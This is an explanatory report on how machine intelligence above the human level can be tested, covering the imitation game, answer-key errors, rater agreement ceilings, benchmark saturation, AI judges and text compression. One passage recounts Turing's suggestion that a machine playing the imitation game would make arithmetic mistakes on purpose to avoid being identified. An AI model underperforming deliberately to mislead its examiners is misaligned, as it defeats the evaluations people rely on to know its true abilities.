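# Testing machine intelligence above the human level with human judges

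## What it means to test a machine that outdoes its examiners

Tests of artificial intelligence (AI) have always depended on people to write the questions, decide the right answers and mark the responses. For most of the field's history this worked because the people knew more than the machines did. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of fraud detection, where a program counted as good if its verdicts matched those of professional fraud analysts. This method becomes doubtful once the program does the job better than the analysts, because a disagreement may then be the program's mistake or theirs, and the analysts decide which.

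*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions two AI results in mathematics from that year: a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Suppose an examiner receives one such manuscript, on a problem that no mathematician had managed to solve. She has no answer key, and neither she nor any colleague could have written the solution, but she still has to mark it right or wrong. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, would help her. Without one, she is in the position that Huyen compares to "a student having to evaluate the teacher's solution". Huyen points out that most people can spot an error in a first grader's sums, but few can do so in mathematics at doctoral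 level.

### The imitation game

The best-known test with a human judge, and one of the oldest, comes from Turing (1950). In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room and exchanges typewritten messages with the other two to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, so the machine competes against a human being, which is how most people now understand the "Turing test". Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes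 of questions.

An interrogator who guesses at random will be right 50 per cent of the time. A machine that holds the interrogator to that rate has fully succeeded at the game, and doing better earns no extra credit. If interrogators took the machine for the human more than half the time, that would show only that it fitted their idea of a person better than the actual person did.

Greater ability can even make the machine lose the game. Turing considered the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine by setting it arithmetic and noticing its "deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. One of his sample exchanges fits this reply. The witness, asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, but Turing does not mention the error.

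Turing knew that the imitation game was narrow, because a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine did play the game well. On that reading, a machine's success is good evidence that it thinks, but nothing can be concluded from its failure.

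French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, illustrated the point with a parable. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers agree to certify that a machine can fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jet aircraft and bats all fail. French concluded that Turing's game tests "intelligence as practiced by a human being", and gave examples of questions that would expose a very intelligent outsider, such as how plausible "Flugly" sounds as a child's name for a teddy bear. He also complained that the game does not measure degrees of intelligence. This is the more serious problem for testing machines above the human level, because the game cannot rank two machines that both pass. Current language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, already pass some versions of the game, which is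 partly why Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reject it as a yardstick in *Position*, a paper that sorts AI systems into levels of ability.

Turing mentioned a variant of the imitation game in which the human player's ability is not the limit. It leaves out the human player and becomes an oral examination, or viva voce, in which an examiner finds out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The candidate can be better than the examiner, but the examiner has to recognise a good answer, so the test is now limited by the judge's ability. Most modern testing of AI resembles the viva.

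### Three senses of "superhuman"

People use the word "superhuman" loosely, and only one of its common meanings defeats an examiner.

A machine may outdo people only in speed or cost. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can process several books in seconds. Ten thousand ordinary answers are too many for one examiner to read, and even one can take a long time to check. Huyen observes that checking a fluent summary of a book may require reading the book. Still, the examiner could have produced any one of those answers and can judge it. Adding examiners or checking a random sample of the answers will deal with the workload.

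A machine may also be better than the best people at a task. Morris and colleagues define their levels by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill: "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th, and "Exceptional" at the 99th, while "Superhuman" means outperforming every human being. Their example of the top level is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein more accurately than the leading scientists can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), "superhuman" has meant only a score above average human accuracy. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence, which requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the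 technology of 2010, and to do so across virtually all tasks. A program could easily beat the average test-taker and still lose to any good specialist, so "superhuman" means little unless the writer names the comparison group. Without further qualification, it should mean better than the best people at a stated task.

Experts can still test some machines that outperform them. A child who knows the rules of chess can confirm a checkmate by a program that can beat every grandmaster. Laboratories can measure a protein's shape and compare it with AlphaFold's prediction.

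The difficulty arises when experts cannot check an answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this situation the "post-comprehension regime". It can occur even when a machine's superiority over people is beyond dispute. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superhuman system might have skills that no human has, such as communicating with animals. The system would outperform all humans by definition, because none of them can do the task, but nobody could say whether its translation of a whale's call was right. The problem does not require an exceptional machine, since nobody today can check an ordinary economist's forecast for 2070 either.

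### What people supply, and what a test can claim

Writing the questions, supplying the answer key and grading the responses are separate jobs, and any one can fail while the others still work. The answer key is the stored set of answers that a grader marks responses against, and it can differ from the ground truth, which is what is actually correct. Marro and colleagues describe how each job can fail. People may become unable to write questions hard enough to separate the best systems, to confirm a reference answer even when a machine proposes one, or to assess a long response as a whole. Marro and colleagues add that examiners stop being able to tell a hard question from a badly posed one, because both produce wrong answers.

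How much these failures matter depends on what the test is supposed to establish. To show that a machine exceeds people, testers need a human comparison group and a measure that is fair to both sides. They can compare two machines without any human performance data, as long as they have a reliable way to tell which did better. That requirement is much easier to meet, which is one reason comparisons between machines may still be useful when comparisons with people have become pointless.

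Saying by how much one exceeds the other requires a scale. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) contains one proposal. For each family of tasks, take the average difference in quality between the machine and a group of human experts, then divide it by the standard error of that difference:

m = (average machine quality − average expert quality) / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

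Here n is the number of tasks in the family, and the machine passes if m reaches a threshold such as 2. The formula is a sensible guard against luck, but m depends on both the size of the lead and the amount of evidence for it, so a large m does not necessarily mean a large advantage. Suppose the machine leads by 2 points out of 100 and the differences have a standard deviation of 20. With 100 tasks, m is 1 and the machine fails. With 400 tasks and the same lead, m is 2 and it passes.

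The remaining claim concerns breadth, or how many kinds of task the advantage holds across. The same proposal measures this as the share of task families in which the machine clears the threshold. That share depends heavily on who drew up the list of families. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) puts it, performance is "only as general as the task set", and the party making the claim chooses the set. A company could honestly report an advantage in nine families out of ten and still have left out ten others in which its system does badly. This is a question of validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure.

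Outside games with a winner and a loser, even the definition of "superhuman" may need a human judge. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines the term formally using games. The machine must outperform a human player in at least one game and do no worse in the others, and human experts must not rate its strategy below average in any game. The paper includes the last condition because in games where both sides can gain, such as a negotiation, beating the other player is not obviously the aim.

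### Checking and solving

If checking an answer is easier than finding it, an examiner can mark an answer that she could not have produced. Factoring is the standard example. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 are correct by multiplying them.

The gap becomes enormous with large numbers, and the RSA encryption system, which protects many online services, relies on it. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains that a computer makes an RSA key by multiplying two large secret primes, and that working backward from the product is exceptionally hard. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a number of 270 digits. Any laptop can multiply the two factors back together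 in a fraction of a second. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, counts this as the second record in 16 days and judges that RSA-2048, which has 617 digits, is still beyond ordinary computers.

Multiplying the factors shows that the answer is right, but not how it was found or how much intelligence went into it. When a researcher's social media post about the earlier record, RSA-260, went viral, Hall asked in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* whether the researcher had really used only "good old pencil and paper". According to Newsroom America, the 270-digit result came from coordinating computing capacity and involved no new algorithm.

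Factoring also lets an examiner write a question that she could not solve herself and still grade the response with certainty. She chooses two large primes, multiplies them, gives the candidate the product and keeps the primes as the answer key. Humans can still do all three jobs, however strong the candidate, though the test covers only one narrow skill.

Now suppose that a city asks a machine for a forty-year flood defence plan. The council can read the plan, but nothing in it can be checked the way the two factors can. Most of its readers will have retired before the result is known. The city can carry out only one plan, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done, and a run of dry decades would make a bad plan look good. For now, the council can judge only whether the plan sounds convincing, and a capable machine may write convincing plans whether or not they are good.

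Many tasks fall between these extremes. Marro and colleagues compare confirming that a 50-page proof is valid throughout with checking whether one particular step follows from the one before it, after somebody has alleged an error there. The second job may be manageable even when the first is hopeless. They call evidence of a specific error, such as a counterexample or a failed test of a computer program, a "witness". A valid witness proves the answer wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove the answer right. This helps a little with the flood plan, since a critic might show that its costs are added up wrongly or that it puts a barrier where there is no river. But a plan free of such errors can still be much worse than another that nobody proposed.

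A single subject can contain both checkable and uncheckable questions. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), short mathematics problems, runnable code and puzzles with fixed constraints are often easy to check automatically, while evaluating fully open-ended writing often requires human preferences or models trained to stand in for them. Both kinds of question arise within a single game of chess, where, as Huyen remarks, it is easier to say who won than how strong a single move was.

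### Ratings and forecast scores

Where a contest has a winner, a rating system can turn results into a scale. The Elo rating, which comes from chess, gives each player a number. If players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, which means ten wins for every loss if there are no draws. A lead of 800 points gives about 0.99. After each game the system adds to A's rating a constant times the difference between the actual and the expected score. With a constant of 20, a favourite who leads by 400 points gains about 2 points for a win and drops about 18 for a loss.

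The Bradley–Terry model expresses the same idea by giving each competitor a positive strength s. A beats B with probability sa/(sa + sb), and setting s equal to 10^(R/400) gives back the Elo formula. Analysts usually fit the model to all the results at once, so the order of the games does not matter. Marro and colleagues write it with the natural exponential and treat questions as competitors too, so a system of strength β answers a question of difficulty θ successfully with probability 1/(1 + e^−(β − θ)). Difficulty is then estimated from the results, and nobody has to label the questions in advance.

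Neither scale has an upper limit, and neither has to include humans. Only the differences between ratings matter, since adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction. This makes it hard to rate a machine that wins every game against people. A lead of 1,000 points fits that record, and a lead of 3,000 fits it slightly better, so analysts need games against opponents of intermediate strength to estimate the gap. What a rating measures also depends on how the winner is decided. It measures skill at chess when the rules of chess decide, but when people vote for the answer they prefer, it measures success with those voters, which may or may not track correctness.

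Forecasts need a different measure, because a forecaster states a probability and the outcome is later found to be yes or no. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing about the questions.

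Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by giving honest probabilities. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, an honest forecaster can expect 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 0.9 can expect 0.25, the same as someone who always says one half. Neither honesty nor skill can reduce the q(1 − q) term once q is fixed. This term varies from question to question, so two forecasters' Brier scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions. People can score a forecast without understanding how the forecaster reached it, but someone has to write questions with clear outcomes and wait for the results.

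## Theory: how human-made answers limit a score

Forecasters are scored against what actually happens, but most AI tests score systems against answers that people wrote beforehand, and some of those answers are wrong. These errors hardly matter while the systems are much less accurate than the people who wrote the answers. Once the systems are more accurate, the errors can determine which one ranks first.

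### Losing marks for being right

Suppose a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on 8 of them. System A correctly answers 90 of the 92 questions where the key is right. On the other 8, it gives the key's wrong answer 5 times and the true answer 3 times. System B correctly answers 91 of the 92 and gives the true answer on all of the other 8.

| System | Sound questions right (of 92) | Bad questions truly right (of 8) | Bad questions that earn a mark | Marked score | True score |
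|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 3 | 5 | 95 | 93 |
| B | 91 | 8 | 0 | 91 | 99 |

B is better on both kinds of question, yet A finishes four marks ahead. A gets five marks for sharing people's mistakes and scores only one fewer than B on the sound questions. A system that never erred would score 92, so any score above 92 means the system shares some of the key's errors. An examiner could conclude this only if she knew how many errors the key contained.

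A faulty key doesn't always change the order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, define the quantities that show why. Let b be a system's true score, p the chance that a right answer earns a mark, and q the chance that a wrong answer earns none. The expected marked score is

pb + (1 − q)(1 − b) = (1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b

If p and q are the same for every system, the key multiplies every gap between systems by p + q − 1. The systems stay in the same order as long as that number is positive and the test is long enough. This happens when the key's errors are unrelated to the systems' errors. For example, if a clerk miscopied 8 per cent of the answers to a yes-or-no test, p and q are both 0.92, the multiplier is 0.84, and true scores of 99 and 93 become about 91 and 86.

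In the first example p and q differ between the systems. Five of A's seven wrong answers earn marks, while B's single wrong answer earns none. Shared errors can even reverse a whole ranking. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions where the key comes from a weaker system and every system under test is right wherever the key is right. Any further question a system gets right is then one the key has wrong, so each improvement lowers its score by one mark. With a key that is 80 per cent accurate, a system with a true score of 85 gets 95, one with a true score of 95 gets 85, and a perfect one gets 80.

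Marks that usually agree with the truth can still rank two systems in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that if the marks are correct for a share r of each system's answers, the ranking is guaranteed to be right only when the systems' true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). In the first example, the marks are correct for 92 per cent of each system's answers, so the gap would have to exceed 16 points. Leading systems often differ by one or two points.

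Systems may share people's mistakes, since they learn from text and labels that people produced. The best-known evidence is old and concerns image classifiers. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong, and about 6 per cent in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It then compared 34 classifiers on only those ImageNet pictures for which reviewers had agreed on a better label. When the corrected labels replaced the originals, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first.

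Some of that swing probably comes from how the pictures were chosen. A close relative of ResNet-18 helped flag the suspicious labels, and a picture entered the comparison only if reviewers preferred the label this procedure suggested. Across the whole test set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking, because the real differences between the classifiers were large enough to outweigh the bad labels. The same share of errors would distort the ranking more if the systems were only a point apart.

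### Re-examining disputed answers

People can repair a key by rechecking it wherever a strong system contradicts it, provided they can recognise a correct answer when they see one. In the example, B contradicts the key on nine questions, so reviewers would check those nine instead of all 100. They would correct eight entries and uphold the ninth, and the scores would become 93 and 99.

The answer key to a programming test is a set of programs that check the candidate's code, and these can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a test made of real software repairs. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the AI company OpenAI that many of the tasks systems often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

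But a review of disputes can find an error in the key only if somebody disputes it. Suppose B did not exist at the time of the review, so the reviewers had only A's objections. A contradicts the key on five questions. A is wrong on two of them, and the key is wrong on the other three. The reviewers correct those three but miss five other errors in the key, because A made the same mistakes. A's marked score rises from 95 to 98. When B is later tested, it scores 94, still four marks behind A, and the test now has a reputation for having been carefully checked.

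Northcutt and colleagues measured how much this kind of search can miss. Their program flagged about 11 per cent of ImageNet's test pictures as suspicious. Experts examined 1,000 unflagged pictures and found problems with 16 per cent of the labels, though in more than half of these cases two labels applied to the picture. Allowing for the unflagged pictures raised the estimated error rate from 6 per cent to nearly 20 per cent.

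The remedy also depends on reviewers who can settle a dispute. Northcutt's experts spent about a minute on each photograph, mostly of animals and objects, and could look up unfamiliar categories, but they initially agreed on only 77 per cent of the pictures and had to discuss the rest. If the eight bad questions in the example were research problems that the reviewers could not solve, B's correct answers would look to them like eight more errors. If they dropped the disputed eight instead, B would be ahead by 91 to 90, but its six-point lead would shrink to one because the dropped questions were those on which B knew more than the reviewers.

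### The ceiling on agreement with human ratings

Summaries, essays and advice rarely have one correct answer, so testers often ask several people to rate each item and then calculate how closely a system's own scores follow the average rating. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relationship. Even a perfect system cannot reach 1 when the ratings come from people.

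The reason is that an average of a few ratings contains some luck. Three other people from the same population would have given a slightly different average. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, works out the best correlation open to a system that knows exactly what the average would be with an unlimited number of raters. If each item has k raters, it is

highest possible correlation = √(V / (V + N/k))

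Here V is the variance of those ideal averages across items, and N is the typical variance between raters of the same item. The fraction under the root is the panel's reliability. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives the same form, in which the ceiling rises with the number of votes.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that when three experts rated the relevance of summaries of news articles, their average rating had a reliability of 0.713, which puts the ceiling at about 0.84. With thirty equally reliable experts, the ceiling would be 0.98. The formula assumes that raters err independently, but these experts had seen one another's first-round scores before giving their final ones, so the real ceiling may be lower.

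A system can agree with people better than they agree with each other without having surpassed them. Huyen reports a 2023 experiment in which the language model GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85 per cent of the time, while the raters agreed among themselves 81 per cent of the time. The formula shows why such a result is unremarkable. Cumlin derived that two similar panels should correlate with each other at the square of the ceiling, and confirmed this by splitting the raters of a set of films in half, which gave the predicted correlation of 0.73. For Narayanan's experts, that would mean a correlation of about 0.71 between two panels, against 0.84 for a system that had learned only the average opinion. Such a system would predict the panel better than a second panel would, without having any information about summaries that the raters lacked.

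More raters reduce the random error in an average, but they can't remove a mistake that all of them make. A reliable panel also may not measure what the tester wants. Narayanan had a language model score 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had also rated. Both panels were highly consistent, but the model's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' averages and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' ratings depended on which article a summary was about and hardly at all on which system had written it, so they were useless for comparing the systems. Compared with the smallest model tested, one 64 times larger agreed much better with the experts but no better with the crowdworkers.

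Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and one dataset is not enough to show how common such splits are. But suppose a superhuman judge of summaries disagreed with the experts because it noticed things they missed. Its correlation with them would be low, as the language model's was with the crowdworkers, and that number alone would not show whether the judge was better or worse than the experts.

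### Saturation

A test with a perfect answer key can also stop being useful once the best systems all get nearly everything right. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top systems score close to the highest attainable score and chance could explain the differences between them. Two systems can both beat every human test-taker and still score far enough apart to rank, so a test is not necessarily saturated when systems pass the human level.

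Akhtar and colleagues compared the best and fifth-best scores on 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. That count depends heavily on how their method treats test size. It treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, so that a few huge tests don't dominate, and this makes ties look more common. When they used the real number of questions, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but fewer than a fifth stayed in the same category of saturation. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this.

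How long would a test have to be to tell a system that is right 99 per cent of the time from one that is right 99.5 per cent of the time? On 100 questions they would make one mistake and half a mistake on average. HumanEval, a well-known programming test, has 164 questions, so a single question is worth more than the whole gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of questions is approximately

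n = 7.85 × D / δ²

where δ is the gap, here 0.005, and D is the variance of the difference between the two systems' marks on a question. If the systems make their mistakes independently, D is about 0.0149 and n is about 4,700. If the better system fails only on questions that the other also fails, D is about 0.005 and roughly 1,600 questions will do. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found from a very large number of real comparisons that D is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is a system's accuracy. That gives about 3,100. By the same rule, telling 60 per cent from 70 takes fewer than 200.

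Adding questions does not make up for a faulty answer key, because the number of errors in the key grows with the number of questions. If the key is wrong on just 1 per cent of 3,100 questions, it contains 31 errors. The two systems would make about 31 and 16 real mistakes, so the key would contain about as many errors as the weaker system makes.

Harder questions might get around this limit, and a single very hard one can be decisive. If a machine solves a famous open problem, nobody asks for a larger sample. But Wang argues that a tester who sets such problems should expect failure nearly every time and will learn almost nothing from the failures. Once systems succeed often enough for the scores to be informative, the usual sample-size arithmetic applies again. Even a long, difficult task yields only one mark, right or wrong. Examiners of people learn more from a hard problem by studying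 how the candidate solved it, and something similar is possible with machines. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares systems on questions they have already answered correctly, though the advantage of judging them in pairs shrinks under stricter definitions of saturation.

### How much labelling an AI judge can save

Thousands of expert marks are expensive, so testers increasingly use a language model as the judge. The AI judge's biases would distort the scores, but a standard method corrects for them. The AI judge marks every answer, and experts mark a small random sample. The tester uses the sample to estimate the AI judge's average error, then subtracts it from the score. The corrected score is right on average, however biased the AI judge is. The method's value depends on how many expert marks it saves.

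Dorner and colleagues prove that using an AI judge can reduce the number of expert marks needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. This limit holds even with unlimited marks from the judge. They also prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's marks are correct no more often than the tested system's answers are. The factor is then at most two, so a tester who needed 1,000 expert marks without the judge would need at least 500 with it.

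An AI judge can mark most answers correctly and still be of little help. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. The judge rejects all 50 wrong answers but also rejects 50 correct ones. Its marks are right 95 per cent of the time, the same as the system's score. Yet half of its rejections are false alarms, ρ² is 0.47, and the factor is 1.9. If the judge instead misses 25 of the errors and rejects 25 correct answers, it is still right 95 per cent of the time, but the factor drops to about 1.3.

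In experiments with language models from 2023 and 2024, Dorner and colleagues found savings below a factor of two almost everywhere, except in cases where a strong model judged a clearly weaker one. The theorem does not depend on the models used, so it still applies even though these are out of date. It covers any cheap source of marks, including crowdworkers who know less than the system they are marking.

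The proof makes several assumptions. Marks are binary, either right or wrong, though a version of the proof for the standard correction also covers judges that state a probability. Experts pick their sample at random. The tester knows nothing in advance about the judge's error rates and has to estimate the judge's bias from scratch for each system. The judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system being tested, which roughly means that judging is no easier than answering.

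Dropping the last condition helps most. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to 20. A judge can be that accurate where checking is easier than solving, or where testers have enough data to train a specialised judge. In tests by Dorner and colleagues, dividing the questions into groups before sampling rarely gained more than a factor of two. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds outside knowledge of the judge's error rates into the estimate. Somebody has to obtain those rates, however, and rates measured on older systems may not hold for a stronger one whose mistakes are harder to spot.

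The theorem also assumes that the experts mark their small sample correctly. If the system's answers are too advanced for them to judge, they have no true marks from which to estimate the AI judge's bias, so they can't correct for it.

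## Theory: why predicting text might measure intelligence

Experts cannot reliably mark answers they cannot follow, but a test of text prediction needs no marker. The machine is given the beginning of a document and estimates how likely each possible next word is. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next, so nobody has to judge the answer. Language models are tested this way constantly during pretraining, the stage of training in which they learn to predict text. Since the 1990s, some computer scientists have argued that the score measures intelligence.

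### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how to turn these probabilities into a score. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. It is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. In this report, pretraining loss means the loss on text that the model did not see in training.

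Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the next three tokens in a text. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2.15, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A model that gave a probability of zero to a token that then appeared would have an infinite loss.

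Losses per token are not comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Bits per byte avoids this problem by measuring loss relative to the length of the text. To calculate it, researchers divide the total loss by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to convert it to bits, then divide by the number of bytes, which in plain English text is the number of characters. The three tokens above have a total loss of 3.32 bits. If they contained 12 characters, that would be 0.28 bits per byte.

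Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) scores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on two sentences about scientists who find a herd of unicorns in the Andes. After "the unicorns spoke perfect", the model assigned "English" a probability of 65 per cent and "Spanish" 18 per cent. Two words earlier, it assigned "spoke" only 0.01 per cent. The whole passage of about 230 characters takes 197 bits to encode using the model's probabilities, or roughly 0.85 bits per byte.

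### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

A computer normally stores those 230 characters in about 1,840 bits. Arithmetic coding, a method that turns a whole text into one number between 0 and 1, could use GPT-2's predictions to store them in about 197 bits.

In the three-token example, the model's probabilities for the first token divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token in the vocabulary. The actual first token has a segment of width 0.5, say from 0 to 0.5. The compressor divides that segment in the same way, using the model's probabilities for the second token. The actual second token gets a quarter of it, say from 0.25 to 0.375. The third gets 80 per cent of that, say from 0.275 to 0.375. The last segment is 0.1 wide, which is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, the probability of the whole sequence. Any number inside it identifies the text, so the compressor picks one with few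 binary digits, such as 0.3125, which is 0.0101 in binary.

The decompressor runs the same model. Since 0.3125 falls in the first token's segment, it outputs that token, gets the next set of probabilities from the model, and continues until it has the whole text.

A better predictor gives the actual text a higher probability, so the final segment is wider and a shorter number can identify it. A segment of width w needs about log₂(1/w) binary digits, or 3.32 for a width of 0.1. Since log₂(1/w) is also the total loss in bits, the loss equals the length of the compressed file, apart from rounding. Conversely, a program that compresses a text to n bits has in effect given it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ.

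However, the decompressor needs its own copy of the model. The GPT-2 used here has more than 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and sending them would take far more data than the 200 bytes saved on the unicorn story. Whether to count the model's size matters in contests based on this idea.

### From a guessing game to a prize

People took the prediction test before machines did. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) estimated the entropy of English, which is the average number of bits per character that the most efficient possible code would need. He asked people to guess a text one character at a time, using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. If all 27 characters were equally likely, each would need 4.75 bits. Shannon could not work out people's exact probabilities from the order of their guesses, so he could only place the entropy between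 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how an ideal predictor would handle any kind of data. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives a program of k bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, and predicts by weighted vote. After 2, 4, 6, 8, a short program that adds two each time predicts 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and predicts 58, but it needs a longer program, so it gets less weight. If some program of k bits describes the true source of the data, the vote includes it with a weight of at least 2⁻ᵏ, so the ideal predictor's total loss can exceed that program's by at most k bits, however long the data go on.

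No computer can carry this out, because no program can compute the length of the shortest program that produces an arbitrary string, known as the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Mahoney gives a short proof in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. If a program could compute this length, a slightly longer one could go through all strings in order and print the first whose shortest program has at least 10,000 bits. But this second program would itself be far shorter than 10,000 bits, so it would print a string that no program that short can produce.

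Real compressors can still be compared with one another, and *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) proposed such comparisons as a replacement for Turing's imitation game. A machine with the probability of every possible conversation could calculate how likely a person is to give each answer to a question and choose its answers with the same probabilities, so an interrogator could not tell it from a person. Mahoney also noticed that a machine can win the game by always giving the most likely reply, because an interrogator may find this more human than the odd things people really say. Compression removes this flaw, because a machine gets the shortest code only by matching the human probabilities exactly. The best of seven compression programs Mahoney tested needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, compared with the upper bound of 1.3 from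 human guessing.

The Hutter Prize, named after the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, turned the proposal into a contest to compress one billion bytes of Wikipedia. According to the prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, an entrant who beats the record by a given percentage receives that percentage of €500,000. The rules count the decompressor as part of the compressed file, because otherwise an entrant could store the text in the decompressor and submit an empty file. They also exclude the large trained networks behind today's chatbots, whose parameters can take up more room than the text. *fx2-cmix*, which won a prize in October 2024, reduced the total to about 110 million bytes, or 0.88 bits per byte of the original text. This is below many estimates for human readers, but the figures are not directly comparable because the file contains formatting code that is easy to compress.

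### Universal intelligence

Predicting well is different from acting well. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, listed compression among the existing tests but doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. They criticized two other tests for only setting problems to be answered, since success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". This criticism also applies to predicting text, because a guess never changes what comes next.

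Their own measure, set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), scores actions. An agent, which may be a program or a person, acts in an environment that returns observations and rewards, with the total reward never above 1. The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward summed over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. As in Solomonoff induction, each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one 10-bit environment counts as much as 1,024 environments of 20 bits. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, would score very low because it plays one fairly complicated game and fails at nearly everything simpler.

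The formula does not refer to humans, and its scale extends far above the human level. At the top is AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts by Solomonoff's method and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody knows where humans would fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that it might not be very high, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

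But nobody can calculate the score of any interesting agent, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity and covers infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and tries to approximate it. This requires the tester to choose a sample of environments and a programming language in which to measure the length of their programs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the choice of language alone can decide the result, since for any environment, some language makes the score depend almost entirely on it. If chess had the shortest program in the chosen language, Deep Blue could score near the top. So the formula doesn't need a human judge, but someone still has to decide which environments count as simple by choosing the language.

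### What authors write down without being able to predict it

Text prediction avoids most of these difficulties. Anyone can calculate a model's loss on unseen text, and two people using the same model and text will get the same number. Mahoney prefers it to the imitation game because the verdict in that game depends on who the interrogator is. The score also isn't capped at the human level, so a machine can keep improving after it has passed every human guesser.

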